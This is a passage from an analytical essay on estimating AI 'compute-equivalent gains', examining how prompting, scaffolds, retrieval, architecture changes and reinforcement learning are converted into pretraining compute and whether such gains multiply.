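Better training may not explain all of that drop, because most of the newer tests involve little mathematics. A meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, which *Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models* (2025) cites, found that chain-of-thought prompting helps mainly with mathematical and symbolic problems and can hurt performance on others. The appendix therefore supports a figure of about 1.5× for general knowledge and common sense, but it doesn't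 show what PaLM's 9× on school mathematics would have been with a better-trained baseline.

Some of the survey's gains are measured on a model that already has other enhancements. One example is the gain from process supervision, which means training a verifier using checks of each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In the experiment the survey draws on, process supervision added 8 percentage points. A model with 200 times the pretraining compute had scored 20 points higher, so Davidson and colleagues calculated the gain as 200 to the power 8/20, or about 8×. This figure applies to a system that already has a verifier, and the gain could be quite different without one.

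Multiplying this 8× by the 26× for verification itself gives about 210×, but that figure is questionable because the 26× comes from GSM8K and the 8× from harder problems and much stronger models. The two gains are in the right order, since the 8× assumes that the verifier is already in place. Lifland and colleagues multiply the two after reducing them to 20× and 5×.

Results on a related technique show how much the measured gain depends on the baseline. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports training small models on GSM8K with reinforcement learning. The untrained model scored 33.1 per cent. Rewarding correct final answers raised this to 53.8, and rewarding correct steps raised it to 63.7. Rewarding steps therefore gained 30.6 points over the untrained model but only about 10 over rewarding final answers, the usual method. Using both kinds of reward equally gave 57.4, less than rewarding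 steps alone and far below the 84.4 predicted by adding the two separate gains to the untrained score.

Microsoft's Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, roughly matched ChatGPT. The survey estimates that this fine-tuning was equivalent to about a 10× increase in compute, the midpoint of a range from 4× to 24×. It gives a range because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute ChatGPT took. The method can help small developers catch up, but it needs a stronger model as a teacher, so it adds nothing to a forecast of the most capable models.

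### How authors choose their comparisons

Flattering comparisons are common in a neighbouring field. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) cites a review by McGreivy and Hakim of 76 papers in which machine learning solved a type of equation faster than standard numerical methods. Sixty of those papers understated how well the standard methods performed.

The same thing has happened in research on language models. In *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, Chandak and colleagues (2025) examined papers that reported improvements from reinforcement learning and found that the scores given for the original models were far below the official ones. In several cases, the model scored lower after reinforcement learning than the original model did when properly tested.

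Part of the problem is that a program usually has to find the answer in a model's output. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) studied four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, each with a base model and a version trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning. On multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, the trained versions scored an average of 22.5 points higher under commonly used scoring programs. The base models had often given the right answer in an ordinary sentence, but the programs looked first for an answer in a special box. When Lyu rescored the same outputs with a program that accepted either form, the gain fell to 4.0 points, which means 82 per cent of the apparent improvement came from a change of format. Format explained almost none of the improvement in a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, so the problem isn't universal.

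Converting such an error into compute magnifies it. Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy* shows that ten times the training compute adds about 12 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. At that rate, 22.5 points would correspond to 75× the compute and 4.0 points to about 2.2×. Lyu used other tests, which have their own slopes, but the example shows how a scoring rule could create 1.5 OOMs of apparent progress.

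### Multiplying the survey's figures together

The highest estimates in the survey are for combinations of techniques, including one of more than 220× for a model that used a web browser and picked the best of several answers. But Davidson and colleagues had reasons to doubt each of these estimates, and still suspected that combined gains are smaller than the product of the separate gains. They left open whether there is a limit to how much enhancements can add to a given model.

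The survey concludes from many rough estimates only that enhancements can cheaply provide improvements that would otherwise take one or two OOMs of extra pretraining. That is reasonable for one enhancement on a test that suits it, although undertrained baselines and favorable tests probably make even this figure too high. The survey gives no basis for adding another one or two OOMs for each new technique.

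Lifland and colleagues tried to calculate a total anyway. To combine two gains, they raise the smaller one to a power between 0 and 1, which they call its composability, and multiply the result by the larger one. With a composability of 1 the gains multiply in full, and with 0 the smaller one adds nothing. For example, they take few-shot prompting as 26× and chain-of-thought prompting as 3×, with a composability of 0.5, so the combined gain is 26 × √3, or about 45×.

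They combined techniques in this way within each of the survey's five types, and by late 2023 the running totals were 169×, 161×, 45×, 44× and 16×. To combine the types, they started with the largest total and raised each later one to a higher power of a constant *M*. For each value of *M*, the table shows the result of their formula for those five totals beside the yearly trend they reported.

| *M* | Total gain | In OOMs | Reported trend (OOMs a year) |
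|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,200× | 3.1 | 0.6 |
| 0.45 | 5,700× | 3.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.6 | 46,000× | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 million× | 6.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 (full multiplication) | 860 million× | 8.9 | not given |

Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, largely by judgement, and asked readers not to take the resulting trend too seriously. They considered every value from 0.3 to 0.8 defensible. Over three years, the resulting trends add up to between 1.8 and 4.8 OOMs, a 1,000-fold difference. They remarked that no enhancement could plausibly make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. Those two models differ by about 4 OOMs of training compute, so a total of 4.7 OOMs is hard to reconcile with that remark. By the end of the project, they recommended that future work mostly forecast performance directly, without converting it into compute.

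One piece of evidence that gains can multiply comes from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several documents. A scaffold called ReAct was worth a 4× increase in pretraining compute, another called LATS was worth 400×, and the two together were worth about 1,800×, slightly more than the product of 1,600×. But all these figures come from plotting scores against the logarithm of compute and drawing a straight line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were 15 points apart. ReAct added 9 points, LATS 39 and the combination 49. On such a line, gains that add in points always multiply in compute, so the result is weak evidence about compute beyond the range of the two models.

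### Retrieval measured again

In *Reusing Pre-Training Data at Test Time is a Compute Multiplier*, Fang, Voice and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of controlled experiment that the 2023 survey had called for. They trained five models, from 6.4 billion to 77.8 billion parameters, each on about 20 tokens per parameter. They let each model look up passages from its own training data while it answered questions from MMLU. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the five unaided scores and used it to estimate the compute an unaided model would need to match each model's improved score.

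The average compute gain from retrieval was 4.9×, which is substantial but far below the 43× from the older retrieval experiment. From the smallest model to the largest, the gains were 5.3×, 7.2×, 4.7×, 4.2× and 2.9×. The largest model gained 1.6× in the humanities and 3.5× in science and mathematics.

The gain falls by about 0.25 OOM for each OOM of training compute between the model with the peak gain of 7.2× and the largest model. A forecaster who applied the average gain to a model of the largest size would overstate the gain by a factor of 1.7, and the error would grow for larger models if the decline continued.

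Some of this decline may be noise. The published ratios divide the compute read off the curve by the compute each model used, and the models' scores lie slightly above or below the curve. If both compute figures are read off the curve, the five gains become 7.8×, 4.9×, 4.3×, 4.0× and 3.9×. The peak disappears, and the decline after the second model is only about 0.06 OOM per OOM. Five models are enough to show that the gain shrinks, but too few to estimate how fast.

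Fang and colleagues also tested two techniques separately and together on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Majority voting alone gave a 2.1× gain, and retrieval alone gave 3.6×. Together they gave 8.1×, slightly more than the 7.5× expected from multiplying the separate gains. This is one of the few direct tests of whether such gains multiply.

In raw scores, voting added 3.7 points and retrieval added 6.1, but together they added 9.4 rather than 9.8. The combination fell short of the sum in points but exceeded the product of the two multipliers in compute because the curve flattens as scores rise, so each further point takes more compute. The curve also came from the team's own five models, and Meta had trained Llama on far more data for its size. The result is good evidence that voting and retrieval overlap very little on MMLU, but it doesn't show whether multipliers combine this well for techniques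 that correct the same mistakes.

### Scaffolds and prompts on newer models

Researchers still use the survey's method. For example, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* gives a gain of about 10× for early reasoning models. Studies of scaffolds have mostly compared one scaffold with another and reported the difference in benchmark points.

The choice of scaffold can make a large difference to a score. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks: 45.9 per cent with a standard scaffold and 55.4 per cent with Anthropic's own. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found much less variation in a controlled comparison of three openly available models in three scaffolds. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3 per cent of the variance in whether a run succeeded,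 against 2.7 per cent for the choice of model. Scaffolds had a larger effect on token use, and one model used twice as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another.

There is no agreement on whether better models gain less from scaffolds. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) lists scores from 33.6 to 53.6 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in different scaffolds on an earlier SWE-bench test. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2 to 77.6 per cent. The narrower range may not mean that scaffolds add less effective compute to newer models, because these models have less room to improve, and where scores are levelling off, a few points may be worth as much compute as 20 points at lower scores.

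*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models in three scaffolds on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds. The prediction failed. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model tested gained the most, and its score varied by up to 28 points across scaffolds. The type of task may explain the disagreement. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Hu et al., 2026) compared ten models and found that better ones gained less from their harnesses when repairing reported bugs but more in open-ended programming work.

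The 2023 survey put the gain from chain-of-thought prompting at about 9× for PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on the same problems. Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, scored 83.8 per cent without examples and at most 74.2 per cent with worked examples from the dataset. Qwen2.5 fell from 88.6 to at most 87.6 per cent. Only Llama 3.1 improved, from 67.3 to as much as 80.3 per cent.

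For two of the three models, the multiplier for worked examples is now below 1. Reasoning step by step still helps, but these models do it without being shown how, because their developers trained them on text that contains such reasoning. Their baseline scores already include the gain that prompting gave PaLM. A forecaster who estimates effective compute from a newer model's score and then adds 0.95 OOM for chain-of-thought prompting counts the same improvement twice.

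## Pretraining experiments that combine improvements

The 2023 survey relied on models that other people had trained. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, first posted in November 2025 and since revised, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT trained their own. They studied only pretraining and scored every model by its loss on the same kind of text. Even with these advantages, which a forecaster combining pretraining with post-training doesn't have, multiplying the separate gains did not give the gain from combining the improvements.

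In 2024, Anson Ho and other researchers estimated statistically that better algorithms had made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The project began with the puzzle that nobody had identified a set of improvements whose gains would multiply to anything close to that figure.

### Four changes, separately and together

Gundlach and colleagues started from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, about one fifty-thousandth as many as GPT-3. They replaced one component at a time with an older equivalent, retuned the learning rate, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

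| Modern component | Older component | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function (a formula applied inside each layer) | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of each word's position | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalisation (rescaling the numbers inside the network) before each step | Normalisation after each step | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler formula for normalisation | Layernorm | 1.09× |
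| Cosine schedule for lowering the learning rate | Inverse-square-root schedule | Under 1.05× |

They count the two normalisation rows as one change, for four changes in total. If the separate gains added in OOMs, the combined gain would be 0.55 OOM (3.55×). They then trained a "Retro" Transformer with all four changes reversed, which made it similar to the original 2017 design. The modern version was only 1.33 times as efficient as the Retro one, a gain of 0.12 OOM.

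Gundlach and colleagues explain this by analogy with a car. A Model T engine might perform far worse in a modern car than in a Model T, because the other parts were not built for it. Judging the modern engine by that swap would overstate its contribution, and the same would be true of every other part. Old components may likewise hurt performance more in a modern network than in the network they came from.

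The researchers also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the gain from switching to the Retro Transformer by the gains from the four later changes predicted 21.7× (1.34 OOMs), but the measured gain was 7.9× (0.90 OOMs). Nearly all of this shortfall comes from the same four changes, so it is mostly the same failure of the rule rather than a second one. For the switch from LSTM to Retro Transformer, the prediction implies a gain of 6.1× (21.7 / 3.55) and the measurements imply 5.9× (7.9 / 1.33).

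The size of that shortfall is uncertain because the 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, whereas the single-component gains come from models of one size. According to a footnote, individual training curves would have given 2.7× and 5.9×. The four changes would then fall short of the prediction by 0.12 OOM instead of 0.43, and the comparison with the LSTM by 0.57 OOM instead of 0.44, so multiplication overestimates the joint gain either way.

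### Taking components out and putting them in

Gundlach and colleagues call the improvements sub-multiplicative, but that description depends on their method. They measured the separate gains by removing components from a modern model. Researchers usually measure a post-training technique by adding it to a plain model, and the two methods can err in opposite directions.

Suppose two components give no gain alone but a 4× gain together. Removing either one loses the whole 4×, so multiplying the removal gains predicts 16×. Adding either one to the old model gains nothing, so multiplying the addition gains predicts 1×. Now suppose the components do the same job, so either one alone gives 4× and both together still give 4×. Removing one loses nothing, so the removal gains predict 1×, while the addition gains predict 16×.

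The Retro experiment resembles the case where components depend on each other, so it is not evidence for the overlap that Davidson and colleagues suspected among post-training techniques. It even suggests that if each component had been added to the Retro model separately, the product of the gains would have been smaller than the joint gain. If components interact only in pairs, that product equals the square of the joint gain divided by the product of the removal gains, which is 0.5× for a joint gain of 1.33× and 2.1× for a joint gain of 2.7×. Gundlach and colleagues did not report the gains from adding components one at a time, so these products are calculated rather than measured.

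The same problem can arise with post-training. If a developer trains a model to rely on a web browser, they will measure a large drop in performance when they switch off the browser, and another when they keep the browser but leave out the training. Multiplying the two effects would count the same ability twice.

### Better data and newer components

Patel and Han varied the training data, which the MIT experiments left unchanged. They trained combinations of seven model recipes and seven bodies of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. The separate gains of 12.0× for data and 3.7× for models multiply to 44×, but the joint gain was 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. In OOMs, the separate gains add up to 1.65, while the joint gain was 1.18.

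Noise alone probably does not explain the difference. At the low ends of their error ranges, the two separate gains multiply to 26×, which is above the 20× at the high end of the joint gain's range. But these ranges cover only one standard deviation, and Patel and Han think the true uncertainty in the model gains is larger because they tuned few settings.

They also report that the gains are mostly independent, which seems to contradict the shortfall. A formula that adds a model effect to a data effect explains 88 per cent of the variation in benchmark scores across their grid. But gains that add in benchmark points multiply in compute only if scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Where that curve is flat, a small departure from additivity in points can be a large one in compute. They also ran each combination only once, so the remaining 12 per cent is a mixture of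 interaction and noise.

The best evidence that pretraining gains do combine comes from Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*. He tested five newer changes on a model with about 51 million active parameters:

- mixture-of-experts layers, which use only part of the network for each token
- Muon, a method for updating the weights
- a hybrid design that replaces six of the eight attention layers with a cheaper form of memory
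- extra normalisation
- a gate on the output of each attention layer

Sengupta tested five changes that can each be on or off. He trained a balanced selection of 16 of the 32 possible combinations, each with two random seeds, and measured each change's average effect on the loss. Mixture-of-experts reduced the loss by 0.098, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019, while the gate had almost no effect. The largest interaction changed one component's benefit by about 0.024, and he concludes that the main gains "mostly combine".

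The curve that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their modern Transformer gives a rough conversion into compute. Near Sengupta's losses, 0.098 corresponds to about 1.8× compute and 0.024 to about 1.15×. A 15 per cent error is unimportant in a forecast spanning several OOMs, although many such errors in the same direction would add up.

The same interaction can matter more for a particular component. It implies that Muon reduces the loss by 0.063 in models without the hybrid and by 0.038 in models with it. The gate is a clearer case of a gain lost in combination. Added alone to the plain model, it reduced the loss by 0.019, about as much as extra normalisation did on average, but the benefit disappeared across the tested combinations. Sengupta warns that his selection of 16 settings cannot separate an interaction between two components from one among the other three, or a single component's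 effect from an interaction among the other four. The figures for Muon hold only if the interactions among three or four components are small.

Sengupta's components may combine better than the MIT team's because they were all developed for modern Transformers, whereas the MIT team put old components into a new design.

### A gain that grows with compute

Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100× at small scale, even after including other papers' estimates for better data, tokenisation and mixture-of-experts layers. That left a gap of at least 290× between their total and the 22,000×. They suspected that some gains grow with model size, so they trained LSTMs and Transformers at many sizes to test this.

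An LSTM reads text one token at a time and compresses what it has read into a fixed-size memory, whereas a Transformer can look back directly at earlier tokens. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the researchers tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They assumed that no model could get below a loss of 1.9 on this text, because language is partly unpredictable, and fitted a power law to the loss above 1.9. The exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro Transformer and 0.093 for the modern Transformer.

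The ratio of two exponents gives the rate at which a multiplier changes. From LSTM to modern Transformer, the multiplier rises by 0.093 / 0.067 − 1, or 0.39 OOM for every OOM of training compute. Between the two Transformers, it rises by less than 0.05. The four later changes together stay below 0.15, the limit that keeps addition accurate to within a factor of 2 over two OOMs. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers exceeds that limit, and treating its multiplier as constant over two OOMs would give an answer wrong by a factor of 6.

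*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* takes 1.3 × 10²² operations as the training budget for 2023, although GPT-4, released that year, took about 1,600 times as much. At 1.3 × 10²² operations, the extrapolated gain from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers is 352×. Chinchilla scaling adds 3.7×, and everything else 2.6×. The total is about 3,360×, or 3.5 OOMs, which is about a factor of 6.5 below the 22,000×. (The conference listing still gives 6,930×, from an earlier version.) At 10¹⁶ operations, the researchers think total progress could be as little as 20×.

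The 3,360× is a product of factors that nobody has tested together. The 2.6× combines the measured 1.33× with an assumed 2× for mixture-of-experts, and the Chinchilla figure comes from a formula.

A larger problem is the extrapolation. Anson Ho, whose estimate the paper tries to explain, finds scale dependence plausible. But in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), he objects to "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude", since the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent. They kept the curves matched to the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 2.7 to 4.6 OOMs. The range includes 22,000×, but also an estimate 40 times lower.

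The curves fit the measured points closely, so statistical error in the exponents is small. Tuning is a more serious concern, because researchers have spent years learning to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Better settings might make the LSTM curve steeper. Gundlach and colleagues tried LSTMs with two layers, but they performed worse than those with one.

### The choice of reference

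A multiplier that grows with compute can be mistaken for a series of new inventions. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) gives an example. Suppose Transformers were *N* times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale, and nobody improved the Transformer in between. An analyst who compared each year's models with LSTMs would still record a further tenfold gain over those seven years, or 39 per cent algorithmic progress a year.

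Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with their own curves. They consider a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, identical in design and trained with more compute each year. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but stays at 2× relative to dense Transformers, which use the whole network for every token.

The published 63 per cent follows roughly from the exponents. If training compute grows 4.5× a year, it gains 0.65 OOM a year. The multiplier over LSTMs rises by 0.28 OOM per OOM of training compute when measured as compute saved, and by 0.39 when measured as extra compute needed, so it grows by about 50 or 80 per cent a year. All of this growth would stop if compute stopped growing.

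The 0 per cent is less certain because it assumes that mixture-of-experts is worth 2× at every scale. In his notes for Forethought, Tillman cites one paper with a gain of 7× at 10²² operations and another with a gain of 20× at only 10²⁰. In both, the gain grows with compute. A commenter on the researchers' own summary, *On the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, reads a third paper as showing a gain of 3× when the network is eight times sparser than a dense one and 6× when it is 32 times sparser. If these figures are right, the same series of models would show some progress against dense Transformers too.

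The size of an OOM also depends on the reference. Because the Transformer curve is steeper, each OOM of Transformer compute is equivalent to 1.39 OOMs of LSTM compute. Suppose a post-training enhancement is equivalent to multiplying an unenhanced Transformer's compute by 5, or adding 0.70 OOM. In LSTM compute, the same enhancement adds 0.97 OOM, or 9.3×, provided that base models with equal loss perform equally well. A forecaster who adds 0.70 to a pretraining total measured against LSTMs is mixing units and undercounts by 0.27 OOM, even if the enhancement's multiplier is the same at every scale.

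### Why past algorithms suited large training runs

The experiments don't show whether algorithmic improvements necessarily help more at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues suspect that developers simply looked for methods that worked well at that scale. They point out that academic laboratories, which have little compute, already do some work on getting more out of small training runs. An AI system told to improve itself on a fixed budget might do the same, and progress could continue without larger runs.

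The MIT result still holds because the multipliers of past algorithms changed with compute, whatever caused those algorithms to favour scale. Cunningham and colleagues accept that this affects their own model. With a bias towards scale, a scaling law for compute shows only the effect of compute. If algorithms and compute were interchangeable, it would also show how much algorithmic improvements raise capabilities.

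Patel and Han offer a related explanation. They think better model designs were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, by preventing numerical failures and memory shortages. Those problems rarely occur in small models, so a compute multiplier measured on small models captures almost none of that value.

Tillman argues that scale also affects which algorithms people discover. An improvement worth little in a small experiment is easy to miss, whereas at today's scale even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. He thinks this could raise or lower forecasts of progress at constant compute. Past progress at constant compute was slower than the usual estimates imply, which is a reason to expect slower progress in the future. But larger runs may make entirely different improvements available, which makes past progress a less reliable guide.

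Other critics think the MIT team tested too little. In a comment headed *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one reader counts six tested innovations against more than 40 in the field, several of them from recent Chinese models. The MIT team replied that the paper covers only 2012 to 2023, the period of the estimate they were trying to explain. This answers the complaint about the historical total but leaves open how newer methods combine. Anson Ho adds that capabilities improved in the year before his article without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

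### What carries over to post-training

Forethought's notes give a reason to expect the multiplier from reinforcement learning, the post-training method behind reasoning models, to depend on model size. The method rewards a model's successful attempts, so a model that almost never succeeds gets almost no reward to learn from. The multiplier could therefore be close to 1 below some size and large above it. A developer who measured it on a small model would then have no basis for forecasting it on a large one.

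Tillman also explains why nobody has repeated the MIT experiment for reinforcement learning. He thinks the main benefit of reinforcement learning is probably that models get better at tasks unlike those they trained on, and he knows of no accepted way to measure this. Reinforcement learning also comes after choices about data, pretraining and intermediate training, each of which may affect the result. Byrnes goes further and lists reinforcement learning, tools and long reasoning as changes that are "not really quantifiable" as efficiency.

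That goes too far for a single test on which unenhanced models can match the enhanced models' score, because the compute-equivalent gain is then well defined. But it fairly describes reinforcement learning as a whole, which has no equivalent of the loss that let the MIT team plot an LSTM and a Transformer on the same chart.

The shortfalls in these experiments cannot be used as correction factors for post-training, because Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han, and Sengupta all trained base models, and their errors ranged from about 15 per cent to a factor of 3, depending on the components and the method of measurement. A direct test would use an old and a new pretraining recipe to train models of at least three sizes each. With three sizes, testing every model with and without the same enhancement would give 12 scores. If the enhancement's multiplier differed between recipes at equal loss,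 the pretraining and post-training gains would interact. If the multiplier changed with model size, the sum would need a CEG that is a function of size instead of a constant.

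## Experiments on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Forethought thinks reinforcement learning on reasoning has probably caused the largest single improvement in AI performance in the last few years. That makes it the most important post-training gain to estimate accurately when calculating a total. It is also hard to express as one multiplier, because it changes both how well a model answers and how long it can usefully reason before answering.

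### How the training works

Developers start with a model that can already attempt mathematics or programming problems, and with a program that can check its answers. In a common method called group relative policy optimisation, the model writes several answers to the same problem. The program marks each answer 1 or 0, and the algorithm compares each mark with the group's average. It then adjusts the model's weights to make answers like the above-average ones more likely.

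The reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can develop whatever reasoning most often leads to a correct one. This reasoning usually becomes longer during training. When DeepSeek trained its R1 model, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, though DeepSeek had not set out to make responses longer.

The algorithm gets no training signal from a problem if every answer in the group gets the same mark. With groups of eight, a model that solves a problem 20 per cent of the time produces a mixture of right and wrong answers in 83 per cent of groups. That share falls to 8 per cent at a success rate of 1 per cent, and to below 1 per cent at a success rate of 0.1 per cent. It is also only 8 per cent at a success rate of 99 per cent, so training problems can be too easy for a model as well as too hard.

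### Better answers and longer answers

Toby Ord (2025), in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, tried to separate the two effects. He compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed Anthropic had built it from. He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. He took the gap between this line and the older model's score, measured at the older model's answer length, as the gain from better answers, and the rest of the rise along the line as the gain from longer ones.

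| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Further gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used about 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers. Researchers at Epoch AI had earlier credited about half of the improvement to each effect, by testing Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning mode off. But even with reasoning off, Sonnet 3.7 wrote about twice as much as the older model, so their comparison included some of the benefit of length.

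The compute multiplier depends heavily on whether the gain is measured at constant length. At 12 points per OOM of training compute on GPQA Diamond, the 9 points gained at constant length are worth 5.6×, while the full 24 points are worth 100×. Both figures describe the same reinforcement learning, but the full gain also requires more than ten times as much computation per answer.

Ord's split depends on the order in which he counts the effects. He measures reinforcement learning at the short length and credits the rest of the gain to length. Suppose the older model would have gained nothing by writing 30 times as much. Then 28 of the 34 points gained on MATH need both the training and the extra length. The Shapley value would split those 28 points equally, giving a total of 20 points to reinforcement learning and 14 to length. Ord is right that most of the gain comes with a higher cost per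 answer, but it doesn't follow that the training contributed only 18 per cent of the gain.

### Exchange rates between kinds of compute

OpenAI published two charts with o1, its first reasoning model. Both show accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, one as reinforcement learning proceeds and the other as the finished model uses more computation on each question. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord read the slopes off the charts. A hundredfold increase in reinforcement-learning compute raised accuracy from about 33 to 66 per cent, whereas a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised it from about 20 to 80 per cent.

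Ord concluded that reinforcement learning needs twice as many orders of magnitude for the same improvement, so going from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times the training. The o1 figures alone give 3.6 orders of magnitude, or about 4,300 times. A later OpenAI chart covering both o1 and its successor, o3, is closer to his estimate, with accuracy rising from about 26 to 88 per cent over four orders of magnitude. He also found that o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1 with a third of the tokens.

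To compare reinforcement learning with pretraining, Ord needed another exchange rate, between training and inference compute. The best-known one comes from Andy Jones's *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021). Jones trained agents to play the board game Hex. The agents were modelled on AlphaZero, which searches through possible moves before each turn, so either longer training or more search could make them stronger. Jones found that about 1.2 OOMs of inference compute could replace 1 OOM of training compute. Aschenbrenner's forecast draws on this result.

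Scaling in Hex is unusually regular. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026) reports that the strength of Jones's Hex agents rose predictably with training compute, and that this relationship changed predictably with board size. In the paper's own experiments on two video games, a rating borrowed from chess also rose predictably, but the average game score did not. In one of the games, the best model size did not grow steadily with compute. The paper argues against expecting scaling laws in every environment, and a rate from one board game is even weaker evidence about language models.

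Ord used a rounder figure than Jones's, 1,000× inference for 100× training, and also cited a 2023 estimate by Epoch AI. The earlier versions of GPT were each about 100× apart in pretraining compute. Since reinforcement learning needs twice as many OOMs as inference, he estimated that matching one of these steps would take about 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning. With Jones's own rate of 1.2 OOMs of inference per OOM of training, the estimate is about 63,000×. The two estimates differ by a factor of 16 because the calculation multiplies exponents, so a small change in one of them has a large effect on the result.

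### Paying once and paying at every use

Even a reliable exchange rate would not make training and inference compute interchangeable. In Ord's illustration, the reinforcement learning that produced the first reasoning models raised the cost of training by about 1 per cent, but using their full abilities made each answer 30 times as expensive. The developer pays for training once, while the cost of longer answers grows with the number of users, how much they use the model and how long it stays in service.

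Suppose a developer spends one unit of compute on training a model and one unit on running it over its lifetime. Making every answer 30 times as long raises the total from 2 units to 31. If the developer instead uses ten times as much compute for training, the training takes 10 units. Under Chinchilla scaling, the network also becomes about 3.2 times larger, so running it takes 3.2 units, for a total of 13.2. A gain from pretraining therefore also increases the compute needed to run the model, though a user can save long reasoning for the questions that need it.

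Which gains belong in the total therefore depends on the forecast. A forecast of whether any AI system will solve a particular hard problem can include gains from long reasoning, as long as somebody would pay for it. A forecast of how much work an AI company could do with a fixed number of chips cannot simply include them, because a system that uses 30 times as much computation per task can do only a thirtieth as many tasks at once.

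### Objections to Ord's estimates

Ord also posted his essay on the forum LessWrong, as *How well does RL scale?* One commenter objected that Ord had compared the two kinds of compute only where both still help. Additional inference eventually stops helping, and reinforcement learning raises the level at which this happens. If the purely pretrained version of xAI's Grok 4 could not match the finished model even with 100 times as much inference, there would be no exchange rate at that level of performance, just as there is no CEG when no unenhanced model can reach the enhanced score.

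Ord agreed that reinforcement learning makes longer reasoning productive, and said he thought this was most of its benefit. They still disagreed about cost. Ord doubted that people who pay about a dollar a day for AI would pay a thousand times more. The commenter replied that models that can complete longer tasks do more valuable work, so customers would pay more for it.

Another objection concerned Ord's explanation for the shallow slope. He had linked it to his earlier estimate that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each operation as pretraining does. The commenter pointed out that a constant disadvantage, however large, shifts a curve on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope, so the disadvantage would have to grow during training to flatten the curve.

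If answer length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, as it did for R1, total compute rises with the square of the number of steps. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many steps, which halves the slope of performance against the logarithm of compute. Ord thought this could account for part of his result. The commenter accepted the calculation but noted that a developer could limit the length of answers, and that companies had so far increased compute faster than they had built new training problems. With more problems, the slope should move closer to that of pretraining. He guessed that reinforcement learning needs 1.5 to 2 times as many orders of magnitude of compute as pretraining for the same gain, while Ord's figures imply 3 times as many. Matching a hundredfold increase in pretraining would then take between 1,000 and 10,000 times as much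 reinforcement learning, compared with 1,000,000 times under Ord's figures.

Others in the discussion questioned whether a single rate was useful, since reinforcement learning can teach skills that ordinary text contains little evidence of. One of Ord's premises, that gains from pretraining had stalled, is also out of date. METR's analysis of OpenAI's base models shows those gains speeding up in 2026.

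### Whether the gain depends on the base model

Ord's evidence doesn't show what the same training would do to a larger or smaller model. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* by applying the same reinforcement learning, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems, to seven sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. They repeated each experiment three times and tested the models on 500 new problems.

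For each model, the share of problems it got wrong fell roughly as a power law in reinforcement-learning compute. The exponent, which Tan and colleagues call learning efficiency, depended on the model's size *N*:

*k*(*N*) = *K*max / (1 + *N*₀/*N*).

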